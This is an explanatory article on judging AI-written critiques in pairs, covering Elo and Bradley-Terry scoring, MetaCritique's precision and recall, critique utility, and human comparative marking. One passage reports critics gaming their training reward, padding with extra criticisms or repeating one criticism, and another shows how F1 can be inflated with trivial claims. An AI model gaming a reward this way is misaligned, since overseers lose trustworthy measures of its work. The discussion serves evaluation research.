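# Choosing Between Two Critiques: Pairwise Judgment of Feedback on Code and Text, and How Reliable It Is

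## Critiques, judges and the two ways of asking for a verdict

A critique is a written assessment that points out the faults in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or an essay, or reports that there are none. Programmers write critiques of each other's code, and referees write them about scientific papers. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now write them too, often about text or code that another model produced. Some critiques are much better than others, so anyone who wants to train a model to criticise well, or to pick one to rely on, needs a way to tell which are good. A common method is to put two critiques of the same work side by side and ask which is better.

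The *answer* is the work being critiqued, so named because it usually responds to a question or an instruction. The *critic* writes the critique, and the *judge* decides how good the critique is. Either can be a person or a model.

### One function, two critiques

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, includes a small security task. A user wants a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and uses startswith() to check whether the result begins with "/safedir". But "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", and it is outside the permitted directory. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code, caught this error and recommended a function that compares whole directory names.

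Take two invented critiques of that answer:

- **Critique A:** startswith() lets through any directory whose name merely begins with "/safedir", so an attacker could read forbidden files. The function also crashes if the file does not exist.
- **Critique B:** The name of the directory is hard-coded inside the function. The "pass" statement in the exception class is redundant.

A's second claim is false, because the function catches the missing-file error, prints a message and returns nothing. Both of B's remarks are true, but neither matters much, and B doesn't mention the hole. McAleese and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms. Most programmers would presumably prefer A, but a judge told to penalize every false statement could justify choosing B, so the verdict depends on the criteria the judge is given.

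*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example of how to put that question to a model. The critiques are of statistical models written as short programs. The judge receives a description of the dataset, a sample of it, the program, Criticism A and Criticism B. It also receives three questions about one criterion, transparency: how clear the method behind the criticism is, how explicitly the criticism identifies the relevant data, and how unambiguous the route to its conclusion is. The judge must write a comparison before returning "A" or "B". Separate prompts cover whether the critique helps a scientist revise the program and whether it fits this particular program and dataset. Each pair of critiques therefore receives three verdicts, which may differ. The team also randomised the order of the critiques to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an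 item because of its place in the order.

In the "/safedir" example, the judge would get the user's request, the function, critiques A and B, and a criterion such as "which critique would better help the programmer make this function safe?" It would not be told what is wrong with the function, though some experimenters do give the judge a *reference bug*, a fault known in advance to be in the answer. If the form described the startswith() hole at the top, choosing between A and B would be much easier.

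Designs also differ in the verdicts they allow. In a *forced choice*, the judge must pick one of the two items, however close they are. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging of answers this way, as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses. Other designs allow a tie. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) showed experienced referees a paper with two anonymous reviews of it, and let them mark "A wins", "B wins" or "Tie" on each of four criteria.

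A judge may have no clear preference between two critiques because they are equally good, or because each is better in its own way, as with A and B. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, annotators read a judge's written reasons and record which response the judge favoured. If the reasons amount to "A is more detailed; B is more concise", with no conclusion, the annotator must choose "Can't tell" rather than "Tie". A slight preference counts as a preference. A forced choice hides these distinctions, because a judge that cannot weigh a serious bug against a false claim must still answer A or B.

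### Three comparisons that look alike

Researchers use the words "pairwise" and "judge" for at least three different jobs.

A judge can choose between two answers. Here it would see two versions of the "/safedir" function, one with startswith() and one with the safer check, and pick the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces typical prompts for this task, in which the judge sees a user's question and the answers of assistants A and B, then gives a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. The only critique involved is the explanation that the judge itself writes.

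A judge can also choose between two critiques of the same answer, as with A and B above. Li and colleagues set this task, as do Fang and colleagues. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) also uses it, to test whether automatic scoring methods can pick the better of two model-written critiques.

Finally, a judge can choose between two critiques that each compare two answers. One critique might favour the safer "/safedir" function because it closes the hole, and the other the startswith() version because it is shorter. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIQUELLM*, tested their critic on 100 items of this kind. Each comparative critique ends in a verdict (win, tie or lose), so two of them can contradict each other. A judge could probably do quite well by comparing the two functions itself and choosing the critique that agreed, while mostly ignoring the reasons given. It could not do this with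 A and B, which contain no overall verdict.

Most studies of how reliable judges are concern answers. Their figures are relevant to critiques, but only as indirect evidence.

### Absolute and pairwise judgment

An *absolute judgment*, which many papers call pointwise scoring, scores one item on its own, such as giving critique A 5 out of 7. A *pairwise judgment* looks at two items together and says which is better. Either format can serve any of the three jobs. For instance, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contains a prompt for scoring the accuracy of comparative critiques from 0 to 1. This is an absolute judgment because each critique gets its own score, even though the critique itself compares two items.

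Pairwise comparison can take many more model calls than absolute rating. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) applies both formats to 232 papers, judging the papers themselves rather than critiques of them. Rating each paper on a scale of 1 to 10 takes one call per paper. The pairwise version used 1,160 comparisons, five times as many calls. Each paper appeared in ten comparisons on average, but together they covered only about 4% of the 26,796 possible pairs.

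Some studies combine the two methods. OpenAI's contractors saw four critiques of the same code at once and scored each from 1 to 7. The researchers then derived preferences from the scores, so a critique with a 2 beat one with a 1. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), four human judges ranked four anonymous review comments on the same code from best to worst, for each of 280 review requests. Each ranking implies six pairwise verdicts. "Pairwise" may therefore refer to how the judges compared the critiques or only to how the researchers analyzed the data afterwards.

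### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is a win rate. It has an obvious weakness when there are more than two critics, since a critic that faces only weak opponents will win a lot. The usual remedy is to give each critic a number, chosen so that the differences between numbers predict who wins. In the Bradley-Terry model each critic *i* has a strength β_i, and, as *BigCodeArena* (2025) writes it for models that generate code, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

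P(i beats j) = e^β_i / (e^β_i + e^β_j)

The Elo scale, familiar from chess, rewrites the same relation in more convenient units. Substitute 10^(R/400) for e^β, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the result is the formula that McAleese and colleagues fitted to their contractors' preferences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On code whose bugs a person had already found, their contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. To turn that into a gap, solve for R_A − R_B:

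R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(0.628 / 0.372) ≈ 91 points

The study's 69% confidence interval for the win rate, 60.5% to 65.1%, corresponds to a gap of roughly 74 to 108 points. A gap of 400 points would mean ten wins for every loss.

The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 500 to every score changes none of them, so Fang and colleagues had to anchor their scale, which they did at 1000. The model also assumes that gaps add up. If X is 91 points above Y and Y is 91 points above Z, the model predicts that X will beat Z about 74% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Judges' preferences may not fit this assumption. If they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, all by the same margin, the best fit gives all three critics the same score, and the ranking doesn't show the cycle.

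Elo and Bradley-Terry scores are computed differently. Elo updates ratings after every match. The new rating is R + K × (S − P), where R is the old rating, S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the step. As *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) points out, this makes the result depend on the order of the matches. If two critics start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once, the one that wins first finishes at about 998.5 and the other at about 1001.5. Bradley-Terry fitting avoids this by using all the comparisons at once. *SciArena* (2025) does it by logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 for the model shown first and −1 for the model shown second, and the fit finds the strengths that best predict the winners. Many papers also call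 scores fitted this way Elo ratings.

Ties usually count as half a win for each side. In a study by Fang and colleagues, experts comparing how well reviews supported their claims preferred the ProReviewer system's reviews in 46.5% of comparisons and those of a rival, TreeReview, in 49.2%, with the remaining 4.3% tied. Splitting the ties gives TreeReview 51.35%, which corresponds to a lead of about 9 points and matches the fitted scores, TreeReview's 1158 and ProReviewer's 1149. The interval for TreeReview runs from 1055 to 1261, so the order of the two means little. The half-win rule also discards information, since two critics that tie a hundred times get the same scores as two that win fifty comparisons each.

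### What people use the verdicts for

The most direct use of pairwise judgment is ranking critics. Ke and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of critiques, one from their own CritiqueLLM and one from another model, and asked it to pick the better one, considering correctness first, then helpfulness, then informativeness. People then checked GPT-4's choices and changed them where necessary. CritiqueLLM beat ChatGPT and was about level with GPT-4. The evidence is useful but not very strong, because GPT-4 was judging some of its own critiques and the human checkers started from its verdicts instead of reaching their own.

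Li and colleagues had three doctoral students make independent choices, which is a better check. Their model judges preferred the CriticAL system's critiques to those of a plain LLM about 97% of the time for transparency and 76% for usefulness in revision. The two judges agreed with the students completely on transparency, and 80% and 90% of the time on usefulness, though the students saw only ten pairs of programs and datasets. *ReviewerToo* (2025) uses the same method to rank human and AI referees together. A model compares two anonymous reviews in random order, and the wins, losses and draws are converted into Elo ratings. The paper reports discrepancies of less than 3% between the judge and human inspection. That is surprisingly low, given that the experts in ProReviewer agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged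 from 0.44 to 0.70 across the four criteria).

Verdicts also serve as training data. A preferred critique and a rejected one make a training pair, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the critic to make the first more likely and the second less likely. DPO again uses the Bradley-Terry model, but a critique's "strength" is now how much more likely the critic is to write it than a fixed earlier version was. The preferences can also come from sources other than a judge. *RbtAct* (2026) derives them from how authors responded to their referees, ranking comments that led to substantial changes above comments that the authors rebutted or deflected.

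*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the use of models to evaluate other judges' evaluations, including scores, reasons and critiques. Some systems give each judgment an absolute score and drop those below a threshold. Others build preference pairs, as in Meta-Rewarding, where one model answers, judges its answers and then compares its own judgments. A third group takes a pool of judgments and either selects the best as the final verdict or writes a new one from the whole pool. Silva et al. are cautious about all these methods. They argue that because models share biases, using one to judge another mostly tests internal consistency rather than truth.

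Choosing the better critique matters most when someone will act on it. Ke and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its own answers using critiques from different models, and GPT-4 then scored the results. Critiques from CritiqueLLM raised the average score from 6.39 to 6.53, and GPT-4's raised it to 6.55. ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers lowered it to 6.30, so a user who chose those would have done better with no feedback.

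## What makes one critique better than another

Critique A of the "/safedir" function finds the security hole but also makes a false claim, while Critique B makes only true claims but misses the hole. Researchers compare critiques using two measures from information retrieval. *Precision* is the share of a critique's claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of the important faults that it mentions. A makes two claims and one is true, so its precision is 0.5, while B's is 1. If the hole is the only important fault, A's recall is 1 and B's is 0.

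### Longer critiques find more and get more wrong

A critic can usually raise its recall by writing more, since an extra claim never reduces the number of faults a critique covers. But a critic that has already listed the faults it is sure of can only add ones it is less sure of, so precision tends to fall. Suppose a program has six important faults and a critic lists its suspicions in order of confidence. Cutting the list off at three different points might give these invented results:

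| Claims | True claims | Important faults covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 of 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

(Some of the true claims are about trivial matters, so they don't count towards the six.) The last column combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

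F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a critic can't score well by neglecting either. A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.

Using F1 means accepting a particular tradeoff between false claims and missed faults. In the simplest case, each true claim matches exactly one of *k* important faults. A critique with *n* claims, *t* of them true, then has a precision of t/n and a recall of t/k, so its F1 is 2t/(n + k). Adding a claim with probability *p* of being true raises the expected F1 whenever *p* is greater than t/(n + k), which is half the current F1. A critic with an F1 of 0.7 can therefore raise its expected score by adding any claim with more than a 35% chance of being true, even though most claims near that threshold will be false. A programmer who has to check every claim by hand would probably want a higher threshold, and a security auditor might accept a lower one. OpenAI avoided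 fixing the tradeoff in advance by having CriticGPT's raters report missed bugs and invented ones separately.

### MetaCritique, step by step

*The Critique of Critique* automates these measures in a procedure called MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4 for every step in its main version. In an invented example, the question is "Pens cost £3 each, with 10% off orders of ten or more. What do 12 pens cost?" and the answer under review is "12 × £3 = £36, and with the discount that is £36 − £10 = £26."

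In step 1, GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question (£32.40) and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references in place of an ideal answer and an ideal critique, which would be expensive to get from people.

**Step 2: splitting.** GPT-4 breaks both critiques into *atomic information units*, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Suppose the critique being scored yields four:

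1. The price before the discount, £36, is right.
2. The answer subtracts £10 instead of 10%.
3. The discount should be £3.60.
4. The total should be £33.40.

The reference critique yields five: the first three of these, plus "the total should be £32.40" and "multiplying £36 by 0.9 would have given the right total".

In step 3, GPT-4 labels the units. For precision, it compares each unit of the scored critique with the question, the answer and the reference answer, explains its reasoning, and labels the unit true or false. Unit 4 is false and the other three are true, so precision is 3/4. For recall, it checks whether the scored critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique. The scored critique covers three of the five, so recall is 3/5. The F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

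Precision is calculated over the critique's own statements, and recall over the reference's. MetaCritique gives every statement the same weight, so a critic can offset a false claim by adding true but unimportant ones. If the security hole is the only statement in the reference, adding B's two trivial remarks to critique A makes three of its four claims true and leaves recall at 1. F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.86, even though the programmer learns nothing useful from the additions.

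### How well MetaCritique did, and against what

The researchers tested the procedure on 100 question-answer pairs from 16 public datasets, covering question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarization. This is direct evidence about critiques, but only of text, because they left out code generation, where finding errors can require special tools. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. The human critiques were much shorter, averaging 3.3 units against 8.1 for the model critiques.

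Two postgraduates then repeated GPT-4's labelling by hand, a third checked their work, and the researchers used the same formulas to compute "gold" scores from the human labels. On the model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 had a correlation of 0.886 with the gold scores, where 1 is perfect. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a score from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.390. On the human-written critiques, the figures were 0.841 and 0.508. Recall alone did nearly as well as F1 on the model critiques (0.831) and slightly better on the human ones (0.844). Precision alone did worse, especially on the human critiques (0.355). The researchers think that figure is so low because people make few factual mistakes, so their precision scores bunch together near the top.

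In a pairwise test, each method had to identify which of the two model critiques had the higher gold score. MetaCritique agreed with the gold standard most often. It beat GPT-4's direct scores by 44%, and it also beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 saw both critiques and picked the better one. A version of MetaCritique that used WizardLM, a weaker open model, for labelling also beat both GPT-4 methods.

This result counts less against pairwise judgment than it seems to, because the gold standard is itself an F1 score. The postgraduates labelled units that GPT-4 had extracted, using references that GPT-4 had written, and nobody asked them which critique was better. If a reference critique missed a serious fault, neither MetaCritique nor the gold standard would account for it, and the correlation between them wouldn't fall. GPT-4's direct choice could differ from the gold standard because GPT-4 judged badly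 or because it gave more weight to one serious fault than to four small ones, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The experiment provides stronger evidence that GPT-4 labels small claims about as well as a person does. GPT-4 matched the annotators' labels 85% to 89% of the time, and an additional postgraduate who labelled a sample of 100 units matched them 85% to 90%.

The ranking of critics also depends on the measure. The researchers used MetaCritique to rank four critic models alongside the people who had written critiques for an existing dataset. The people had the highest precision, 83.2%, so a reader who mainly wants to avoid false claims would rank them first. But their recall was only 60.7%, and they came fourth out of five by F1. AUTO-J, an open model with 13 billion parameters, came first by F1, with a precision of 76.4% and a recall of 70.7%.

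### Judging a critique by the revision it produces

Another approach is to have someone revise the answer using the critique, then check whether the answer improved. A programmer who followed critique A would probably close the hole after wasting a few minutes on the imaginary crash, while one who followed B would tidy the code but leave the hole open. A is clearly better by this criterion, and the judge doesn't have to weigh false claims against real bugs to reach that verdict.

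Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, argue for this criterion by showing how badly a simpler one can fail. CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, counts a critique as good if it ends with the correct verdict on whether the solution is right. Tang and colleagues had people rate the quality of each critique, and found that 26.0% were of low quality but had the right verdict, while 14.6% were of high quality but had the wrong one. These figures imply that the verdict was right for 86% of the low-quality critiques and 79% of the high-quality ones, so in this sample a correct verdict was, if anything, a slight sign of a worse critique.

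RealCritic instead has a model criticize a solution and then correct it, and measures how often the corrected answer is right. It has five sets of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. About half of the solutions are already right, so a critic that never changed them would score about 50%. The models tested date from 2024. GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 65.6%. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 30.5%, which is lower than if it had left every solution unchanged.

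These scores mix the ability to criticize with the ability to solve problems. A model can ignore the solution, work out the answer from scratch and get full credit for a worthless critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to catch this, but a strong solver could presumably still make up for a weak critique when it writes the correction. The method also needs questions with known answers, and it is too coarse to rank two critiques of the same solution, because they tie if both lead to the right answer.

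*The Critique of Critique* tests whether critiques with a higher F1 lead to better revisions. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each of the two model-written critiques, and then GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the revisions. The critique with the higher MetaCritique F1 tended to produce the better revision, and choosing critiques by precision or recall alone worked less well. So the two criteria overlap, at least when GPT-4 writes the references, labels the units and does the revising.

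### When people prefer the less useful critique

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define a critique's utility as the probability that a revision based on it is better than the original answer. To estimate this, they had a model write five revisions from each critique. A judge model compared each revision with the original twice, once in each order, and scored the revision 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The critique's estimated utility is the average of the ten scores.

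They trained one set of critics to write critiques with high utility. They trained another set on the same judge model's direct preferences between pairs of critiques, which is the usual use of pairwise judgment in training. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the first method used graded scores and the second used only wins and losses. Still, the results favour utility. With critics based on LLaMA-3-8B, they measured how many answers were right after revision:

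| Source of critique | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short Python programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Untrained critic | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferences | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| Critic trained on utility | 71.0% | 41.1% |

The Python figures are some of the best evidence available on critiques of code, because running the programs on test cases shows whether a revision works without relying on a judge. Training on preferences gave no improvement on Python, and training on utility gave a modest one of less than two percentage points over the untrained critic.

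Yu and colleagues then asked people to compare the critiques, and separately the revisions, for 200 answers. The table gives the utility-trained critic's lead over each rival, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Rival | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained version of the same model | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Version trained on preferences | +8.5 | +20.5 |
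| LLaMA-3-70B, a much larger model | +50.5 | +19.5 |

People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques almost as much as the utility-trained critic's, and much more than those of the other two rivals. But its critiques led to revisions no better than theirs, with almost no difference among the three. On question answering, the utility-trained critic led the untrained model by 20 points on critiques but trailed it by 5 on revisions. With 40 answers per task, 5 points is only two answers, so this reversal could easily be chance.

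The evaluators' reasons suggest an explanation. They tended to choose the preference-trained critic's work for its thorough analysis, but its suggestions were often vague and it sometimes misidentified the problem. The utility-trained critic gave clearer instructions. A critique's usefulness depends partly on who uses it, and LLaMA-2-7B, which wrote these revisions, probably needed clear instructions more than an experienced programmer would because it was small and weak even by 2025 standards.

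Measuring utility still requires a judge to decide whether the revision is better than the original, unless there are tests to run or known answers to check. The pairwise judgment has therefore moved from critiques to answers. A worse critique can also get a higher utility when the original answer has no faults. The ideal critique of a correct program is that nothing is wrong, which leads to no change, a tie and a utility of 0.5. A critique that prompts a cosmetic rewrite could score higher if the judge prefers the result.

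### Whole critiques and single criticisms

A long critique usually contains some good points and some bad ones, and a single verdict doesn't show which are which. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews of scientific papers into single criticisms and had specialists rate each one. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. This too is direct evidence about critiques, though the work being critiqued is scientific papers.

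The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it gets the top rating at every step. Unlike MetaCritique, this scheme gives more weight to a correct remark about a flaw in the method than to one about a typo.

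| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. The choice between A and B involves the same tradeoff. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant.

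The scientists also judged whole reviews, with results less favourable to the AI. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of 109 judgments, and the other two models' reviews in about 30%. Kim and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent because GPT-5.2 ranks first among the models in both. But a reviewer whose criticisms are better on average might be expected to score above 48.6%, especially when ties count in its favour.

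One likely reason is that the human reviews contained more criticisms, averaging almost nine per paper, while the AI reviewers were limited to five. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate of good criticisms, but the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total, about twice GPT-5.2's 259. An average over single criticisms, like precision, doesn't measure how much a reviewer leaves out. The top-rated human also had an advantage in a comparison of overall quality because the scientists had picked that reviewer for overall quality.

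For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, so 908 criticisms have ratings from two people. The two raters agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but on significance only 59.9% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, much of the agreement on correctness could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 for correctness, which implies that random labelling with the same proportions would have produced agreement about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided labels better and gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. A judge choosing between A and B has to decide whether a criticism matters, and by both raw agreement and AC1, experts agree less on that than on whether the criticism is true.

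The same study shows a problem with measuring recall against a single reference critique. Kim and colleagues used a model to match criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper. They estimated that one human reviewer raises only 25.8% of the points another raises, and that an AI reviewer raises 27.1%. A second expert would therefore get a recall of about a quarter if one expert's review served as the reference. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in any human review, yet the scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that did match.

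### Scoring critiques against human ones

Despite this problem, human critiques can be a useful standard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses them to assess critiques that compare two answers and then choose one. As with the verdicts in CriticBench, the right choice often came with bad reasons. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match a human one, so some of these critiques may have been sound but made different points.

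To find a better training signal, the researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tried three ways of predicting the labels. The first was to ask a model directly whether each critique was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%, no better than chance. For the other two, the same models extracted the arguments from each critique and from a human one, and the researchers computed the F1 score of the match. Accuracy rose to 86% for Gemini and 78% for GPT-5-mini when every argument was included, and to 92% and 86% when only the main arguments were. The sample is small (Gemini's improvement from 73% to 92% amounts to nine critiques), but the gain is large for both models. Adding the match on main arguments to the training signal also made a 7-billion-parameter model better at choosing between answers on all seven benchmarks tested.

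When the researchers trained the critic with recall as the reward, it produced more and more criticisms, and its performance on benchmarks fell. When they rewarded F1 instead, with enough training it repeated the same criticism many times, so they had to instruct the model computing the match to check for repetition first. A pairwise judge that favors long critiques would create similar incentives.

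Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques of the same comparative kind to train a model that writes a list of key points for each new pair of answers. A second model marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, they define

precision = m / (m + e), recall = m / (m + u + e), F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits two and misstates one has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, because it reduces precision as well as recall. Unlike MetaCritique's precision, this one counts only points on the list. It doesn't penalize valid observations missing from the list, which is sensible given how little expert reviewers' comments overlap, but it doesn't penalize invented ones either. If the security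 hole were the only key point for "/safedir", critique A would score a perfect 1 despite its false claim.

For critiques of code, there is less evidence that these scores agree with expert opinion. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers on code review published between 2015 and 2025. Many of the benchmarks score a review comment by how many words it shares with a single comment by a human reviewer. This method can score a comment that uses the right words about the wrong line higher than one that finds a real vulnerability but describes it in different words.

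More recent benchmarks often use a model as the judge instead. Most of these do not report how well the judge's scores correlate with those of human experts. The correlation may well be good in some cases, but readers cannot tell. Khan and colleagues recommend that every such benchmark report this correlation on a separate set of examples that experts have rated. They also found that many studies with human evaluators leave out how many there were, how expert they were or how often they agreed. They found no benchmark for revising code that reports whether the revised program builds and passes its tests, although this is one of the most direct ways to check whether a critique helped.

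## Why compare critiques instead of scoring them

If one contractor gives critique A of the "/safedir" function 5 out of 7 and another gives critique B a 4, A may be better, or the first contractor may just be more generous. If one person judges both critiques together, their generosity raises both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher. This is the main argument for pairwise judgment. It is a strong reason to have the same person judge both critiques, but a weaker reason to show them side by side.

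### Errors that two critiques share

People use rating scales differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a harsh one who never goes above 0.4. If each reads a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score. Adding a constant to one reviewer's scores wouldn't fix every mismatch, because one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 may correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

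Some answers are also harder to critique than others. It is easier to write an impressive critique of a program full of obvious bugs than of one with a single subtle fault, so a critique of the subtle fault that scores 4 may be better work than a critique of the obvious bugs that scores 6. Comparing two critiques of the same program keeps the difficulty constant, and having one person judge both keeps the rater constant too.

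The algebra is short. Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, presents it for exam scripts, which British examiners compared in pairs to check that different exam boards had similar standards. For critiques, let S be a critique's quality, F the rater's severity and e the private error, which affects only one critique:

score of A = S_A − F + e_A

score of B = S_B − F + e_B

score of A − score of B = (S_A − S_B) + (e_A − e_B)

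The severity has gone. Anything else that lowers both scores equally, such as the difficulty of the program, drops out in the same way.

How much this helps depends on the size of the shared errors. Suppose severity has a variance of 1 across raters, and private errors have a variance of 0.5. If two raters score one critique each, each score has an error variance of 1.5, and the difference between the scores has a variance of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. If one rater scores both, severity cancels and the variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If critique A is better by one point and the errors follow a normal distribution, the two raters will put A ahead about 72% of the time and the single rater about 84%.

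The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed the theory of paired comparison in the 1920s, used a more general formula for this variance:

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B

The σs measure how much the judge's impression of each item varies, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. In the example above, r is 2/3, which reduces the variance from 3 to 1. Thurstone expected a judge's mood to make r positive, because a judge in a generous mood is generous to both items. He also expected contrast to have the opposite effect. As Bramley puts it, a tall person may look taller beside a short one. A mediocre critique may likewise look excellent beside a terrible one. If the two effects offset each other and nothing else changes, r is 0 and the variance is 3 again.

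Some of a rater's errors about the answer don't cancel out when the rater compares two critiques. A rater who wrongly believes that the startswith() check is safe will mark critique A down for raising a false alarm, even though A is right, but will have no reason to mark B down.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique. The critic learns to increase that predicted score. Developers usually fit reward models to pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the differences between the reward model's scores. If rankings are enough to train a reward model, asking people for absolute scores seems unnecessary.

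### The same rater, scoring separately

A rater who scores two critiques separately is equally severe with both, unless their standards drift in between. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels out severity as well as a direct comparison does. Showing the critiques together is therefore worthwhile only if it has another benefit, such as reducing the errors specific to each judgment.

There is some evidence that comparing works better than scoring, though it doesn't come from critiques. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Some workers entered a number for each item, and others saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each worker had scored higher. Since both scores came from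 the same worker, differences in severity between workers cancelled out in both conditions.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
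| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring on every task. (Taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means the share of verdicts that disagreed with one another.) Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two items by privately scoring each one first. But the gains were modest on the tasks most like judging a critique. Comparison reduced the error by 2 percentage points for taglines and 6 for spelling mistakes, and the workers who compared paragraphs for spelling were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

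A comparison also gives less information than a score because it has only two possible results. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only when they have low enough error to make up for this, and suggest first testing both formats on a few items with known answers.

Research on exam marking is less favourable to comparison. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher studied English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Judges had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 markers had scored them. According to *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, Benton and Gallacher kept the same pairs but replaced each judge's verdicts with those implied by one marker's scores. These reconstructed comparisons predicted the pupils' results on other tests at least as well as the real ones did.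 The advantage of pairwise judgment seemed to come from collecting many judgments of each essay and combining them in a statistical model.

Comparing essays wasn't quicker than marking them either. A comparison took about 3.5 minutes and marking an essay took about 7, but each essay appeared in almost 14 comparisons, which came to 23.5 minutes per essay. Having two people mark each essay took 14 minutes and predicted the other results about as well.

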